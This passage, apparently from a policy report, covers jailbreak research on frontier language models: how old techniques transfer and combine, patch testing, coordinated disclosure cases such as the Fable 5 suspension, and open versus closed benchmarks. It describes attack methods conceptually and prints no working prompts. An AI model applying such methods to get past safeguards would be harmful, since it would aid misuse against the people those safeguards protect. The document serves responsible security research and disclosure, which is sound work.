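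An attack's age was no better a predictor of success. AIR, from an October 2024 paper, worked on 78% of requests to GPT-5.1, a model released more than a year later, while AIM, from June 2025, never worked on it. The ranking of general approaches also reversed between models. Attacks that adapt to the model's answers averaged 71.5% success on GPT-4 and 26.8% on GPT-5.1. Attacks that generate many candidates and keep the best averaged 45.0% and 50.9%, respectively.

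GPT-OSS-120B resisted half of the attacks completely, yet one succeeded on 82% of requests and another on 51%.

*JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published attacks on four Llama and eight GPT models and also found lower success rates on newer models, most clearly within a family. It reports that attacks sometimes fail on small models because the models can't follow a complicated jailbreak and give incoherent answers. A low success rate on a small, old model may therefore mean that the attack needs a more capable target, and it could do better on a current one.

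### Old techniques against the flagship models of mid-2026

All ten of those models are now out of date. *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's leaderboard, covers four models that were their developers' flagships in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, most from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, plus a few of their own. They wrote new versions of nearly all of them because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts in circulation.

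Of the 1,500 combinations they tested, a program drew 1,000 at random and one experienced tester picked the other 500. The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks). Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each had to pass three rounds, separately for each model and field:

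1. It had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests.
2. It then had to work on at least 12 of 24 new requests.
3. Finally, it had to work on at least 54 of the field's 72 requests, and Timm and colleagues counted it as universal if it did.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
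| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the expert's were universal in at least one field. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert hadn't tuned the combinations to any particular model, so someone attacking only Gemini could probably do better.

The counts are more likely to be too low than too high, because an answer counted as a success only if three automated judges agreed. Timm and colleagues compared the judges' decisions with human labels on 600 answers and found that the judges missed 23.6% of the real successes and accepted 2.3% of the failures. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate, so the counts measure how often the safeguards failed, not how much an attacker would have gained.

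Given these results, it is hard to justify publishing a technique just because it is old. Even if a developer has blocked every well-known prompt that uses it, the technique can still work when reworded or combined with others. The same problem arises with a new attack that researchers demonstrate only on a retired model. Nobody can use the attack against that model anymore, but a full description gives attackers one more technique to combine with the 67.

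Timm and colleagues found that some old techniques made no difference or lowered the success rate, and that others helped on one model or in one field but not elsewhere. They don't report how old each technique is, or how well the original public prompts would have worked. Knowing which combinations still work would save an attacker the most time, and the public version of the report leaves out much of that detail. Its chart of the most and least useful techniques identifies them only by number. Timm and colleagues sent the unredacted report to the developers before publication and offer it on request to governments, safety institutes and established security researchers.

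### How far to trust a clean result

The zero results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are weaker evidence than they seem that old techniques no longer work on those models. If a share q of random combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none among 1,000 would be (1 − q)^1000, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 0.3%. With more than 100 million valid combinations, roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks could exist and a test of this size might still find none.

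The test also left out attacks that repeatedly adjust a prompt based on the model's answers. Timm and colleagues say these attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. AISI, which had privileged access, did find universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore warns that a model without a known universal jailbreak is "not certified secure".

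A newer version of a model isn't always safer. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Davies reports that a model's general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). The time some models resisted jailbreaks rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which he attributes to work on safeguards.

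These tests are also becoming outdated. The software version tracker endoflife.date lists a GPT-6.2 Sol released on 17 November 2026, four months after FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Prompts selected on small open-weight models

Some teams go further and publish working prompts, on the ground that they found them on small, old open-weight models. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that this can be risky. The team wanted a set of test prompts that would work on many models without fresh tuning. They ran four existing attacks on four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a standard list of 200 harmful requests. They then pooled the resulting prompts and kept the 500 that had worked on the largest number of the four models.

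These prompts, selected by counting how many small models each one worked on, succeeded an average of 81.8% of the time on ten models not used in the selection. Zhang and colleagues also picked 500 prompts at random from the same pool, and those succeeded 53.1% of the time. Much of the transfer therefore came from the counting, which takes no skill. Researchers who fill an appendix with their most reliable examples may be making the same kind of selection unintentionally.

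The prompts worked on a larger model even when none of the small models used to select them came from the same family. When Zhang and colleagues removed both Llama models from the four small models and rebuilt the set, the success rate on Llama 3.1 70B fell only from 93.8% to 93.6%.

In a wider test on 13 models, they report that every model, including OpenAI's reasoning model o1, gave harmful answers to more than 60% of the prompts. But their own tables show a success rate of only 7.0% against one of the evaluation models, Llama3-8B-RR, a version of Llama 3 with an extra defence trained into it. Evidently a specific defence can stop most of these prompts, although simply being newer or larger didn't protect a model.

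This result applies less clearly to a jailbreak team today because the models are from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI scheduled o1 for shutdown in October 2026. Zhang and colleagues also used only attacks that produce readable prompts. Liao and Sun's gibberish suffix, found by a search on four open-weight models, had failed on every request to GPT-4.

Before publishing prompts used to attack an old model, researchers can easily check whether they still pose a risk by sending each one several times to the main current models. They can then withhold those that work. This may barely hinder replication, because others can still rerun the remaining prompts on the original open-weight model. But the researchers should report success rates for both the full set and the published part, since the withheld prompts are probably the strongest.

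### Testing whether a patch holds

Researchers often justify publishing a prompt by saying that the developer has patched it, but they should test this claim before relying on it. The simplest test is to resend the original prompt and see whether it fails. The number of failures they need depends on how often the prompt used to work. If nothing has changed, a prompt that used to succeed on a share p of tries has a (1 − p)^n chance of failing n times in a row. Getting that chance below 5% takes six failures for a prompt that worked 40% of the time and 59 for one that worked 5% of the time.

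An attack may also fail repeatedly on an unpatched model because the replicator's version differs from the original in small details. Fang and colleagues took six rebuilt attacks that had fallen furthest short of their published success rates and corrected small differences in wording, settings and retries. This cut the average shortfall from 16.2 percentage points to 7.6, with no change to the models.

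Errors can also be mistaken for refusals. Anthropic has removed the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the newest version of its API returns an error if a request includes it. Many older attack scripts use this setting. If a script counts everything except a harmful answer as a failure, it will report that the attack is completely blocked even though the model never received the prompt.

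An old open-weight model is useful here as a control. Its parameters don't change, so if the same script still succeeds on it at the old rate, the script is probably working. A full test would go in this order:

1. Rerun the original prompt with the original settings, on the patched model and on the control.
2. Try simple variants, such as a different wording of the same idea, other harmful requests, or the addition of one well-known technique. Decide how many to try before starting.
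3. Try the original and the best variants on related models, including the developer's smaller models, older versions still in service, and copies on partner platforms, which may have different safeguards.
4. Record for every test the date, the exact model version, the platform, the settings and the number of tries. Developers can change a hosted model's filters without changing its name.

Suppose a team reported a jailbreak in March, and the developer announced a fix a few weeks later. The team's log might look like this.

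| Date | Model | Input | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Reported model | Original prompt | 20 of 50 |
| 3 March | Open-weight control | Original prompt | 30 of 50 |
| 2 April | Reported model | Original prompt | 0 of 50 |
| 2 April | Open-weight control | Original prompt | 31 of 50 |
| 2 April | Reported model | Ten variants, five tries each | 9 of 50, from three of the variants |
| 2 April | Smaller model from the same developer | Original prompt | 14 of 50 |

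The control did about as well as before, so the script works and the 50 failures on the reported model are real. The developer has blocked that prompt, but three variants still work and the smaller model has no effective protection. It would be too early to publish even the original prompt, because attackers could use it unchanged on the smaller model and might find the variants as quickly as the team did.

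A developer can block a particular prompt by filtering its text or training the model to refuse it, without necessarily fixing the weakness that made it work. Other prompts that exploit the same weakness may still succeed. A classifier that looks for a type of harmful content, like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5, may block more variants, but testers have to check whether it does.

A model can block nearly all of the direct jailbreaks in a test and still be vulnerable to an older method of writing new ones. *aiXamine* (2026) rates models' resistance to jailbreaks from 0 to 100. Gemini 3 scored about 95 and 96 on two sets of direct jailbreaks but only 20 on PAIR, a 2023 attack that keeps adapting its prompts to the target. GPT-5 scored 75 on PAIR and Claude 4.5 scored 96, so a model can resist both kinds of attack. Because these are different attacks rather than variants of one, the scores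 don't isolate the effect of any patch.

If every variant fails, the team can report that it tried ten variants on a given date and none worked, which is a narrower claim than saying the weakness is gone. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers turn each jailbreak they learn of into a reusable test for future models. Outside researchers can do the same with their own attacks and rerun the test before releasing anything they withheld.

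## Delaying publication while developers respond

Under coordinated disclosure, researchers tell the developer about a jailbreak and delay publication so that the developer has time to patch it. The delay protects people only if somebody uses it to make the jailbreak less dangerous. Replicators have to wait, but they eventually get everything the researchers meant to release. By then the developer may have changed the model, in which case replicators can't rerun the original test.

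### The steps in order

For a jailbreak, coordinated disclosure goes roughly like this.

1. The researchers save the evidence before they contact anybody: prompts, answers, exact model versions, settings and dates. A developer that acts quickly may make the result impossible to rerun within days.
2. They try the attack on other developers' models, because each developer with the same weakness needs its own report.
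3. They read the terms of each reporting channel before using it. Some channels require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which can rule out publishing anything at all.
4. They send each developer a working prompt, some saved answers and a proposed publication date.
5. The developer checks that the jailbreak works, judges how serious it is and decides what to do about it.
6. The researchers retest the attack, using variants as well as the original prompt.
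7. They publish, and state when they told each developer, what each one changed and what they are still withholding.

Most problems arise at the fifth step, where the researchers depend on the developer's priorities. They should decide in advance what they will do if a developer disagrees about the severity or never answers.

### What the wait can buy

A new safeguard classifier is usually the quickest fix, because the developer can retrain it without changing the model. But a classifier trained in a hurry may block many harmless requests along with the jailbreak.

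A change to the model takes longer and often arrives only with the next version. People can keep jailbreaking the old version until the developer retires it.

Sometimes notifying the developer can't produce a fix. In June 2026 the security firm Paradigm Shift told Apple about a flaw in the chips of several older iPhones, then published working code that exploits it. According to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026), the flaw affects the first code a phone runs when it starts. That code is part of the chip, so Apple can't correct it with an update on phones people already own.

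For an open-weight model, advance notice lets the developer improve its next release and warn companies that run the current one, which can then add their own filters. But nobody can make an attacker with a downloaded copy add filters.

### Ninety days' notice to OpenAI

In the best-known early example, from 2023, Nasr and co-authors, a team led from Google DeepMind, found a simple prompt that made ChatGPT output passages memorised from its training data, including some people's contact details. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages with about $200 worth of queries.

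"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" describes a flaw in ChatGPT that the researchers found on 11 July 2023. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. As far as they could tell, the attack worked on no other company's hosted model, so they only needed to set a deadline for OpenAI.

It is less clear what OpenAI had changed by the time Nasr and co-authors published. They judged that publishing was safe, but warned that blocking one prompt doesn't fix the underlying weakness, since the model has still memorised the text. About a week after publication, users reported that ChatGPT was answering such prompts with a warning about its terms of service.

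Nasr and co-authors then held back very little. They printed the prompt, which let readers try the attack themselves. They also printed samples of the extracted text and explained how they had checked the passages against a large collection of web pages.

### Fable 5: from release to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had written a report on how to get past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

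Kahn (2026), writing in *Fortune*, says it is unclear why Amazon tested the safeguards and when it first contacted Anthropic. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond before the government got involved. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives this sequence, largely from unnamed sources:

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
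| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about its report. At least five other companies call that evening or the next morning |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details |
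| About 5:30 p.m. | The White House sends a letter putting both models under export controls |
| About 10 p.m. | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |

The directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

### How serious the Amazon jailbreak was

The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reviewed their report at Anthropic's request. In the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, she says the researchers tested the technique on known vulnerabilities and on code in which they had planted flaws, and found nothing new in real software.

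Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. It repeated the exploit demonstration on other models, and it reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. About 100 cybersecurity professionals also wrote, in an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls, that several other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi 2.7, could review code for flaws in much the same way.

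These outside views support Anthropic but are only partly independent. Anthropic chose Moussouris as its reviewer, and she also signed the letter. The signatories were campaigning for a particular outcome. Their claim seems to rest more on experience with such tools than on a rerun of Amazon's tests.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, and accused the company of a "lack of seriousness". In a statement quoted in *Policy Pulse* (2026), Anthropic objected that a "narrow potential jailbreak" was no reason to recall a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It wanted any power to order such a recall to be exercised through a transparent process set out in law.

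Both complaints may be fair, since the jailbreak could have been minor and Anthropic could still have dismissed it too quickly. In June there was no shared scale for judging the jailbreak's severity and no agreed response time for judging Anthropic's reply.

### The new classifier and the return on 1 July

Moussouris wrote that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. The company says it blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

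The new classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, the sort of drawback Moussouris had predicted. The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and covers only the reported technique. Anthropic gives no figure for variants. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

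The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary reportedly wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

The technique became public long before the fix. Moussouris described it in a blog post, and Kahn repeated it on 15 June. The disclosure probably did little harm, because the public couldn't use Fable 5 at the time and weaker models could already do the same work. The suspension protected the unpatched model as well as a publication delay would have, but every customer lost access for about two and a half weeks. A confidential report with a short deadline might have produced the same classifier while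 the model stayed in service.

### Pliny's claims in June and July

According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator separately claimed in June that he had got harmful cybersecurity and chemistry content out of Fable 5, and later posted what he described as its system prompt. Anthropic replied that his examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. It didn't confirm that the system prompt was genuine.

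The two cases are easy to confuse. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says only that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days, which could describe either. The export controls followed Amazon's report, and Anthropic announced its new classifier in response to that report, so the classifier is not evidence for or against Pliny's claim. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported so far were minor and that nobody had found a universal one.

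On 24 July 2026, Pliny announced that he would withhold a claimed universal jailbreak for a disclosure period, although he had posted his June results openly. Until he publishes the method or a developer confirms it, outsiders have only his word for it. A jailbreaker in this position can make the claim more useful, at little risk, by naming the developers he has told, the kinds of request he tested and the date the period ends.

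### When the same jailbreak works on many models

Nasr and co-authors had one developer to notify, but Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, had several. In September 2025 he was planning to release a tool that generated practice data for systems that monitor AI agents when he noticed that one of its prompts could become a jailbreak template. He got it to work on one model in two or three hours, and within about three days he had confirmed that it worked on three of four leading models.

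He then tried to warn every affected developer, using informal channels when he couldn't find official ones. Some fixed the weakness, while others released new flagship models without addressing it. In October 2025 he emailed screenshots of several very harmful answers to the address SpaceXAI (then called xAI) gives for such reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he got only an automated reply.

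He later tested the template with 179 harmful requests on 23 models from seven companies. On the nine most vulnerable models, it got fully harmful answers to between 84% and 100% of the requests. It got none from three newer Anthropic models, although it had worked every time on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Grok 4, a SpaceXAI model, had been among the easiest to jailbreak in autumn 2025. In the later tests, it gave fully harmful answers to only about 11% of the requests, and the newer Grok 4.5 did so for at most one request. SpaceXAI hasn't confirmed whether Barton-Cooper's report contributed to the improvement. A researcher who gets no reply from the developer has to keep retesting to find out whether anything has changed.

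A jailbreak that affects several developers may be fixed at a different time by each one. Suppose it affects seven developers, each with an independent 80% chance of fixing it within 90 days. The chance that all seven fix it in that time is 0.8^7, or about 21%. Researchers who wait for every developer can't publish until the slowest has fixed it, and if one never does, they never publish.

For open-weight models, there may be no date when the delay can end. The template worked on more than 97% of requests to one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

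Developers may fix the same jailbreak at different speeds. If one fixes it and announces the details before the others have, attackers learn what to try on the remaining models. It therefore makes sense for researchers to notify all the developers at the same time and ask them not to disclose the method until a common date.

Barton-Cooper published his results about 11 months after he started contacting developers. He named the general techniques behind the template, all of which were already public, but withheld the template and the details of how it combined them. Affected developers and government safety institutes can ask for the full version. The delay kept one effective template private, but it couldn't stop other people from finding the approach. In the meantime, Pliny independently published a jailbreak for GPT-5.2 that used a similar idea.

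### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave blame much of this on the reporting channels. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. Both companies require researchers reporting jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to be accepted into a bug bounty programme and sign an NDA. Anthropic's NDA forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed them. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

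Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they run. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons and found nowhere to describe a method rather than a single bad answer. They also dispute Google's reasoning because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

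Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, announced when the model returned, is much more open than its weapons programme. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other developers about it, and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic made it more open because of government pressure, not because cyberattacks are the greater danger.

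They ask every developer to do four things now:

- Limit NDAs to full prompts and harmful outputs. Researchers could then publish a general account after a fix or a reasonable period, and could warn governments and other affected developers at any time.
- Publish the criteria for judging severity, ideally with a right of appeal to an independent expert.
- Keep reporting channels open all year and for all the main kinds of harm, in place of contests that last a month or two.
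- Share jailbreak data and defences with other developers regularly, and disclose how much sharing goes on. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement that allows it.

In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse. It would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. The developers would have a limited time to fix the problem. The clearinghouse would then help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from the developers' contributions, and release statistics on how long it took to fix each model.

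The model for this is CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's existing process. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that government guidance on setting up such programmes for software came out the same month, so developers who want to set up their own can draw on that.

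A clearinghouse would have spared Barton-Cooper most of the work of finding the right people at each company. It could pressure an unresponsive developer to fix a problem only by publishing its record, and it couldn't recall open-weight models. Its large stock of working jailbreaks would also be a tempting target for thieves. The proposal comes from people who report jailbreaks, and developers might object that a high-level account can reveal more than its author thinks. Even so, a limited NDA seems better than a permanent one, because a permanent one gives researchers a reason to avoid the official channel and post their findings online.

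### Fixed deadlines or waiting for a fix

A fixed deadline gives the developer a reason to act, because the researchers publish on the announced date whether or not the developer has finished. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, he and Barton-Cooper say companies dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix. Some may prefer not to acknowledge a report, since a written record of a known danger could count against them in court. If publication depends on a fix, such a developer can postpone it indefinitely by doing nothing.

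Secrecy also loses value over time, because other people may find the same jailbreak. If there is a 50% chance that someone else will find it within six months, and the rate of discovery stays constant, the chance after t months is 1 − 0.5^(t/6). That is about 29% after three months and 75% after a year. The chance probably rises much faster for models that testers can jailbreak for a few hundred dollars using public techniques.

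The case for waiting is that a published jailbreak can't be taken back. The 90-day convention comes from software security, where someone who learns of an unpatched flaw in a program can switch the program off. Disclosing a jailbreak mostly lacks this benefit, because the people it endangers are usually the victims of whoever uses it. They may never have touched the model, and a warning gives them little to act on. If a template gets a model to give real help with a biological weapon, it is hard to see what publishing the template on day 90 would achieve beyond publishing the finding alone.

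Researchers can also publish sooner after a fix to a hosted model than after a fix to ordinary software. Software users may take months to install an update, so researchers often withhold details for a while after its release. A developer that fixes its own hosted service protects everyone on that service at once, so researchers need to wait only long enough to check that the fix works, including on partner platforms.

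Delaying publication "until it is fixed" is a poor condition by itself, because the developer usually decides what counts as a fix. Some weaknesses are also hard to separate from useful behaviour, as Moussouris argued about Fable 5. If researchers wait for a complete fix in such cases, they could end up never publishing, or push the developer into blocking a great deal of legitimate work.

Releasing different artifacts on different dates would resolve much of the disagreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar approach, with NDAs that let researchers publish a general account after a set period but keep full prompts confidential. A team could start from a schedule like this and adjust it to the severity of the jailbreak.

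| Artifact | When to publish |
|---|---|
| Bare finding and aggregate results | On a fixed date, such as 90 days after notice, whether or not there is a fix |
| Conceptual description | On the same date, unless the idea is new and the possible harm severe |
| Full algorithm and code | Once the researchers' own retests on the main hosted models fail, or at a later fixed limit if the harm is modest |
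| Template and working prompts | Once they fail on every hosted model still in service. If they also work on a capable open-weight model and the harm is severe, not at all |
| Harmful outputs | According to their content, since a fix to the model doesn't make them less useful |

The fixed date for publishing the finding keeps pressure on the developer and stops it from burying the result. Attackers get the template only after it has stopped being useful on hosted models. The delay also makes replication harder, because other researchers get the material they need most after the original model has changed. Giving a few outside groups gated access during the delay reduces this problem.

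## Letting others check results they cannot fully see

During a staggered release, other researchers see the claim but not all of the evidence, and they may never see the most dangerous material. They can still check a good deal if the original team plans for it. Two jailbreak benchmarks have taken almost opposite approaches.

### An open benchmark and a closed one

JailbreakBench publishes nearly everything. For each attack, its repository stores the working prompts, the model's answers, the judge's verdicts, the settings and the number of queries. Anyone who adds an attack must submit its prompts and settings. Chao and colleagues suggest including prompts for Vicuna and Llama 2, so that readers can compare a new attack directly with older ones.

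Besides arguing that attackers have little left to learn, Chao and colleagues had practical reasons for openness. Some websites where people shared jailbreaks had gone offline. Stored prompts also save work for people who test defences. For example, Chao and colleagues tested a defence called SmoothLLM on GPT-3.5 by reusing the prompts that PAIR had already found for that model, instead of running the attack again. The success rate fell from 71% to 5%, though an attack adapted to the defence might do better. Within two months of the first release, other groups were using the prompts, the requests or the judge.

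*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, withholds its prompts, templates, code and the names of its attacks. It starts from 264 plain harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm. MLCommons sent these to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then rewritten using twelve known attacks. It analysed eleven and dropped the other because of a limitation in its judge.

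Across the eight models, the average share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them. The share rose by about 21 percentage points on the three smaller models, so it must have fallen by an average of about half a point on the five larger ones.

| Material | JailbreakBench | MLCommons v1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | All 100 public | Chosen from a public set of about 12,000 |
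| Names of the attacks | Public | Only broad categories public |
| Working prompts | Public | Authorized reviewers only |
| Model answers and verdicts | Public | Authorized reviewers only |
| Judge | Model, instructions and error rates public | Stages, scoring rules and error rates public; models, instructions and thresholds for authorized reviewers |
| Results for each model | Public for each attack | Overall result only |

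MLCommons had a different reason for not breaking down each model's results by type of harm. It thinks results this sensitive need margins of error, and it can't yet calculate margins that account for the judge's mistakes. It plans to publish the breakdown once it can, but expects to keep the results for weapons of mass destruction pooled across models.

The paper reports only one review of the withheld material by the time of publication. A member organization looked at how MLCommons had implemented the attacks, but the paper doesn't name the organization or give its findings. MLCommons also showed preliminary results and its disclosure plan to its working group and outside experts, and child-safety specialists reviewed the plan for their field. Their advice is useful for deciding what to publish, but it isn't an independent check of the answers and scores.

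### Keeping developers from training on the test

MLCommons cites misuse as one reason for its secrecy. The other is that developers could train their models on public prompts and improve their scores without making the models any harder to jailbreak. Suppose a model refuses 95% of a benchmark's published prompts but only 60% of new prompts made by the same attacks. The published score would be badly misleading, and nobody would know without testing the model on new prompts.

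Something like this may have happened with JailbreakBench. After its release, the success rate of Zou and colleagues' suffix attack on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%. Chao and colleagues think safety patches probably caused the fall. They had earlier measured 47% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4, so the fall was presumably on GPT-3.5. The lower figure doesn't cover newly generated suffixes, and Chao and colleagues advise against judging a defence by the stored prompts alone.

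A developer could also train a model to give answers that a known judge scores as safe, so MLCommons hides the details of its judge. Chao and colleagues publish theirs but forbid submitters from using it to develop attacks or defences. They may also inspect entries by hand for false successes.

The argument about training seems stronger than the one about misuse. MLCommons took all its attacks from papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so an attacker can get most of them elsewhere. Knowing the names of the most successful ones would save an attacker some time, but probably not much. But a developer would gain a lot from the exact prompts.

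Keeping prompts secret also limits which models MLCommons can test. Sending a prompt to a hosted model gives the model's developer a copy. MLCommons chose open-weight models partly to control who keeps the prompts, so the benchmark has no results yet for closed models, such as GPT-6 Astra or the Claude models.

### Publishing the judge's mistakes

A judge's error rates are safe to publish, and they let readers correct a reported success rate. If the judge counts a share f of harmless answers as harmful and misses a share m of harmful ones, then

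true rate = (reported rate − f) / (1 − f − m)

On 300 human-labelled answers, Chao and colleagues' judge had f = 11.6% and m = 5.5%. They report a 34% success rate for PAIR on GPT-4, so the corrected rate is (0.34 − 0.116) / 0.829, or about 27%. The correction is rough because the judge's error rates may be different on the answers PAIR elicited.

The same calculation exposes a problem in the MLCommons results. MLCommons reports that its judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. With those error rates, the judge would have flagged at least 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe, but it flagged only 18.65% in the main test. The formula therefore gives a true rate of unsafe answers of about −42%, which is impossible.

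The error rates therefore can't apply to the main test. They come from 859 labelled answers to a different set of requests. The rates may differ because this sample contained fewer plain refusals, which are easy to judge correctly. MLCommons warns readers not to treat its rates as precise, but the published figures don't show how far off 18.65% is, or in which direction. Someone with access to the saved answers could find out by labelling a random sample from the main test.

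Readers can also work out how much data lies behind some of the results. Each type of harm has 24 requests, and eight models answered them, giving 192 answants without an attack. The starting rate of 1.56% for violent crimes is therefore 3 unsafe answers out of 192. The largest increase in the benchmark, 15.11 points, starts from this small base. Across all 11 types, 234 of 2,112 answers were unsafe, which matches the reported 11.08%.

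These checks can find errors, but they can't establish that the experiment took place, since invented numbers can also add up.

Sanitized examples, which leave out the dangerous details, show readers what kind of answer the judge counted as unsafe, which a percentage can't. MLCommons includes them among the things a benchmark may publish, although its own paper has none. Researchers tend to choose clear examples, so picking ten answers at random, and keeping any that look like mistakes, would give readers a fairer idea of the judge's standards.

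### Independent replication and confidential review

A matching result from an independent team is better evidence than any document the original researchers could write. Whether the team reruns the original prompts or reimplements the method, success shows that the attack worked on one version of a model, on one date, according to one judge. If both teams use the same judge, they share its mistakes, so the second team should score some of the answers by hand.

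A failed replication is harder to interpret. MLCommons couldn't reproduce some of the success rates reported in the papers that introduced the attacks in its benchmark. It suggests several reasons, including different definitions of success, newer models and attacks tuned to models it didn't test. But it doesn't say which attacks fell short, because their identities are secret, so other researchers may go on relying on those papers. MLCommons could avoid this by publishing replication results for a longer list of attacks, without saying which of them are in the benchmark.

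In a confidential artifact review, outsiders inspect the code, prompts and logs but don't necessarily run anything. This takes less work than a replication and can reveal mistakes that readers of the paper couldn't notice. For example, one of the MLCommons attacks used Qwen2.5-7B, one of the eight models under test, to help write its prompts, so the prompts may have worked unusually well on that model. MLCommons discovered the overlap only after running the tests. It disclosed the overlap, kept the result and calculated that removing the attack wouldn't change the model's grade.

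Outside readers couldn't have spotted this, since the paper doesn't identify the attack. A reviewer comparing the code with the list of models might have caught it in an afternoon. But reviewers see only what the researchers give them, and reading code doesn't prove that it produced the published numbers, so reviewers should at least rerun a random sample.

### Hidden tests on submitted models

Developers submit their models to a hidden-test server, which runs secret attacks on them and returns a score. MLCommons already splits the more than 24,000 prompts per language in its general safety benchmark between a public practice set and a secret official one. It plans to use the secret set in its next jailbreak benchmark and to offer jailbreak testing as a service.

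A server like this ensures that every model faces the same attacks and that developers can't train on them in advance. But outsiders still can't tell whether the attacks are good or the judge is fair. If the model stays on the developer's own computers, the developer can also record the prompts as they arrive, so the attacks may not stay secret. Preventing this requires the developer to upload the model itself, which companies with valuable closed models may refuse to do.

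Developers can also use the scores to pick a version that looks safer than it is. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true unsafe rate of 18%, to a test of 264 prompts. The standard error of each score is √(0.18 × 0.82 / 264), or about 2.4 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors below the true rate. The developer could then advertise a rate of about 13.6% without having made the model any safer. Limiting the number of submissions and publishing every score would prevent most of this.

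### Committing to a file now and revealing it later

Researchers who can't yet show anyone their prompts can use a cryptographic commitment to prove later that they had them. The commitment relies on a hash, which is a fingerprint of the file.

1. The researchers put the prompts, answers, settings and dates in one file and stop editing it.
2. They add a salt, which is a long random string.
3. They run the salted file through a standard hash function, such as SHA-3.
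4. They publish the hash somewhere with a date they can't alter, such as a preprint server, and name the exact function they used.
5. They keep the file safe, with copies in more than one place. If they lose it or change a single space, the hash becomes useless.
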